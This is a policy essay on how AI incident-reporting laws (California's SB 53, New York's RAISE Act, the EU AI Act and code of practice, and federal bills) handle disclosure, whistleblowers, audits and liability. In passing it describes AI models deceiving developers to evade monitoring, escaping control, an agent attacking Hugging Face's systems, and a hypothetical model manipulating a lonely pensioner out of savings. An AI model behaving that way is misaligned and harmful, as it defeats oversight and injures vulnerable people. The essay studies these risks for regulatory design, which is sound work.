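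A law that waives fines for reported incidents does not prevent bad publicity. Danish incident reports fell by half once journalists could read them, so protecting AI developers from punishment may achieve little unless the reports are also confidential.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

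Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

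A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Normally every three months, the largest developers also send the office a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All of these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

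SB 53 only partly separates reporting from punishment. The emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general sues developers that break the law. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, and the reporting rules don't stop the attorney general from using a report against the developer that filed it.

The penalty for hiding is also small. It is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

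The definitions leave out a lot. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems that month, five days before OpenAI announced that its own agent was responsible. Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so California could have required a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether it met those conditions.

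The computing threshold also leaves out some companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in late January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed it, and only OpenAI counted as a large developer. A company that reached the same abilities with less computing power would not have to report to California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

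The emergency office's first yearly summary of the incident reports isn't due until January 2027, so there is no official count yet. The summary will be anonymous and combine all the reports. A count near zero would be hard to interpret, because the definitions may exclude most of what went wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

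### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows less time to report and sets higher fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate, voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their own duties under the Act.

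| | What developers must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually national authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
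| EU code, Commitment 9 | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European list covers much smaller harms than California's. A single death or serious damage to property can be enough. But Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, point out that a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. If a phone network's AI gradually gave some districts worse service, that wouldn't count. Agarwal and Nene also write that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures, partly for fear of their reputations, so operators probably wouldn't report such a case voluntarily.

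Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but so far it applies to little. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026) explain that later amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. They also note that developers need to keep logs for only six months. If an attacker corrupts an AI agent slowly, the relevant logs might be gone before anyone notices.

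In the EU, a developer of a general-purpose model reports incidents to the same body that may later fine it. The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the European Commission. European officials must protect trade secrets, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can report what their company won't. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them weren't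 yet illegal.

SB 53 partly solves this. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not when they talk to a journalist. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the new law. An engineer outside safety work who sees the same danger has to rely on older laws for protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

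The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The EU has extended its whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and outsiders can't tell whether that's true. California law makes such cases easier to bring. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not spoken up.

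Employees can sensibly report to a body that punishes, because they are usually reporting someone else's conduct. But the attorney general still has to understand the reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. It also says companies tend to improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously.

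### Audits, federal bills and outside researchers

An outside audit raises the chance of exposure without anyone having to confess. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically feasible, so a good audit today makes concealment riskier but can't rule it out.

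In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups told the US Senate that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for audits that were both independent and compulsory. Three bills before Congress would now go some way towards this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

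- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act relies on such organizations too, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

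All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expose concealment, because the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a report. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and by then developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

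The Trump administration is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and creating a body to audit the auditors.

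The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private auditors are needed, since there are only about five leading developers. A government team could be faster and more independent. But without enough staff to keep up with every release, it would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without reviewing them.

Researchers with no contract can also find problems, but a company's terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who finds that a chatbot will defraud pensioners may lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter. A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended one for outside evaluators shortly before SB 53 passed. Brundage and colleagues would limit it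 to people who follow accepted practice, so that criminals couldn't gain protection by claiming to do research.

### Separating reports from liability

The aviation-law scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed going further by separating AI incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. Aviation already works this way. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to help prevent future crashes and don't assign blame. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A victim's family can still sue the airline, but must prove its case with other evidence.

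After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, such investigators could have examined the transcripts and warned other developers about the weakness the agents had used. Courts would have decided separately what OpenAI owed.

Trout and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose severe incidents and collecting reports of the rest in a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on NASA's. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before paying a major claim. That would give companies a reason to write down what went wrong, even though lawyers often advise them not to.

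Critics can reply that a company could build a forbidden capability, report it and claim immunity, much as Southwest nearly avoided a fine by disclosing its missed inspections. Chatzipanagiotis's separation avoids the worst of this if it protects only the report, because a prosecutor who learns of the same conduct from an employee or an audit could still bring a case.

The boundary is hard to enforce, however, because a report also shows investigators where to look. If the law lets them use the evidence they find that way, the promise gives the company little protection, but if it doesn't, prosecution may become nearly impossible. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses. A legislature could avoid both problems by protecting a developer's reports about a capability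 it found, but not reports about its later decision to sell the model.

### What the public loses, and who watches the regulator

Confidential reports may help a regulator while leaving everyone else uninformed. California's yearly summary won't name companies, so it won't help a bank choose an AI supplier. SB 53 informs the public better through the documents that developers publish. A company that redacts one must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

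A regulator could apply a similar rule to incident reports by keeping each one secret until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and then publishing it. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they announce it. Some AI problems can't be repaired in 90 days, and developers would have reason to exaggerate how many. People already harmed by an incident shouldn't have to wait for the report to be published.

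If only the regulator reads the reports, it may also become too friendly with the companies that send them. The few people who understand the most capable models move between companies and governments. Of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi or advised on it, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the emergency office that receives California's reports. Such moves don't prove undue influence, and the emergency office needs experts. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

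Companies also try to influence the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic may have thought that a modest bill was more likely to pass. But even a company known for disclosing more than it must proposed rules that critics found too weak, so its voluntary disclosure can't replace a duty on all companies to disclose.

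The best protection against a captured regulator is probably to have more than one route for information. In California, any member of the public can report an incident, and employees can go to the attorney general. If either route reveals something a developer told the state's emergency office a year earlier, people can ask why the office did nothing.

A duty to report findings can also discourage testing, as the earlier testing formula showed. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, not just incidents. Suppose that under such a duty a company expects to lose 1 by running a test, because it would have to report a bad result. It will skip the test unless the expected penalty for skipping is more than 1. A fine of 10 with a 20 per cent chance of detection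 would be enough, because the expected penalty is 2. So a duty to report capabilities needs a duty to test for them, and someone has to check that the tests are rigorous enough.

### One finding under each set of rules

A company's testers might find that its customer-service model can persuade a lonely pensioner to hand over their savings. The EU bans selling or using AI that exploits people's age to distort their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. Selling the model without safeguards might break this ban. Discovering the ability in a test breaks no rule, but a written record of the discovery would make a later sale look much worse.

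Even if the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, California doesn't require it to report the finding, because nobody has lost money and the model deceived an imaginary pensioner rather than its developer. Theft by deception can count as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses. At $20,000 a victim, that would take more than 50,000 victims, and a court might not treat their losses as a single incident. The company must assess its model under its published safety framework, but it wrote that framework itself and could have left fraud out.

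California's rules therefore reward silence at this stage. The company breaks no reporting rule if it fixes the model quietly, and publishing the finding would bring press coverage but no legal protection. The tester who found the problem would have trouble using SB 53's whistleblower protection, because the danger is probably too small to count as catastrophic. New York's rules would probably have the same effect.

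The EU code gives the company more reason to report the finding. Companies that sign it must test for harmful manipulation, among other risks, and describe the results to the AI Office when they release a model. The code focuses mainly on manipulation of large populations, so the company could argue that one pensioner in a simulation is too minor to mention. That argument weakens if the company sells the model to thousands of call centres. With yearly revenue of $10 billion, it would risk a fine of up to $300 million for leaving the finding out, compared with $1 million for hiding a reportable incident in California. But the AI Office could also use an honest report against the company, so the company's lawyers would probably keep the description as short as they could.

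Under the June bill, the company might have to report the finding itself, if regulators counted fraud as a dangerous capability. It would then have a reason to drop the pensioner test next year. Under the SAFE AI Act, it would gain less by dropping the test, because government evaluators would run their own. But those evaluators might never think to test the case of a lonely pensioner, and then only the company's testers would know about the problem.

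With all four parts of the recommended design in place, the company would have to run a standard fraud test and report a bad result to a body that can't fine the company. No court could use that report against the company. The company would still be punished for selling the model without fixing it, and punished more if it had hidden the result. Reporting would therefore be the company's best choice, provided it was willing to fix the model. A company that intended to sell the model anyway would still have a reason to hide the result, and only audits or its own staff would be likely to stop it.

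Suppose the company says nothing, releases the model, and a real pensioner loses $30,000. SB 53 still requires no report, because nobody was physically hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. Under the EU code, the company might have to report within 15 days if the AI Office counts a person's savings as property and considers the loss serious.
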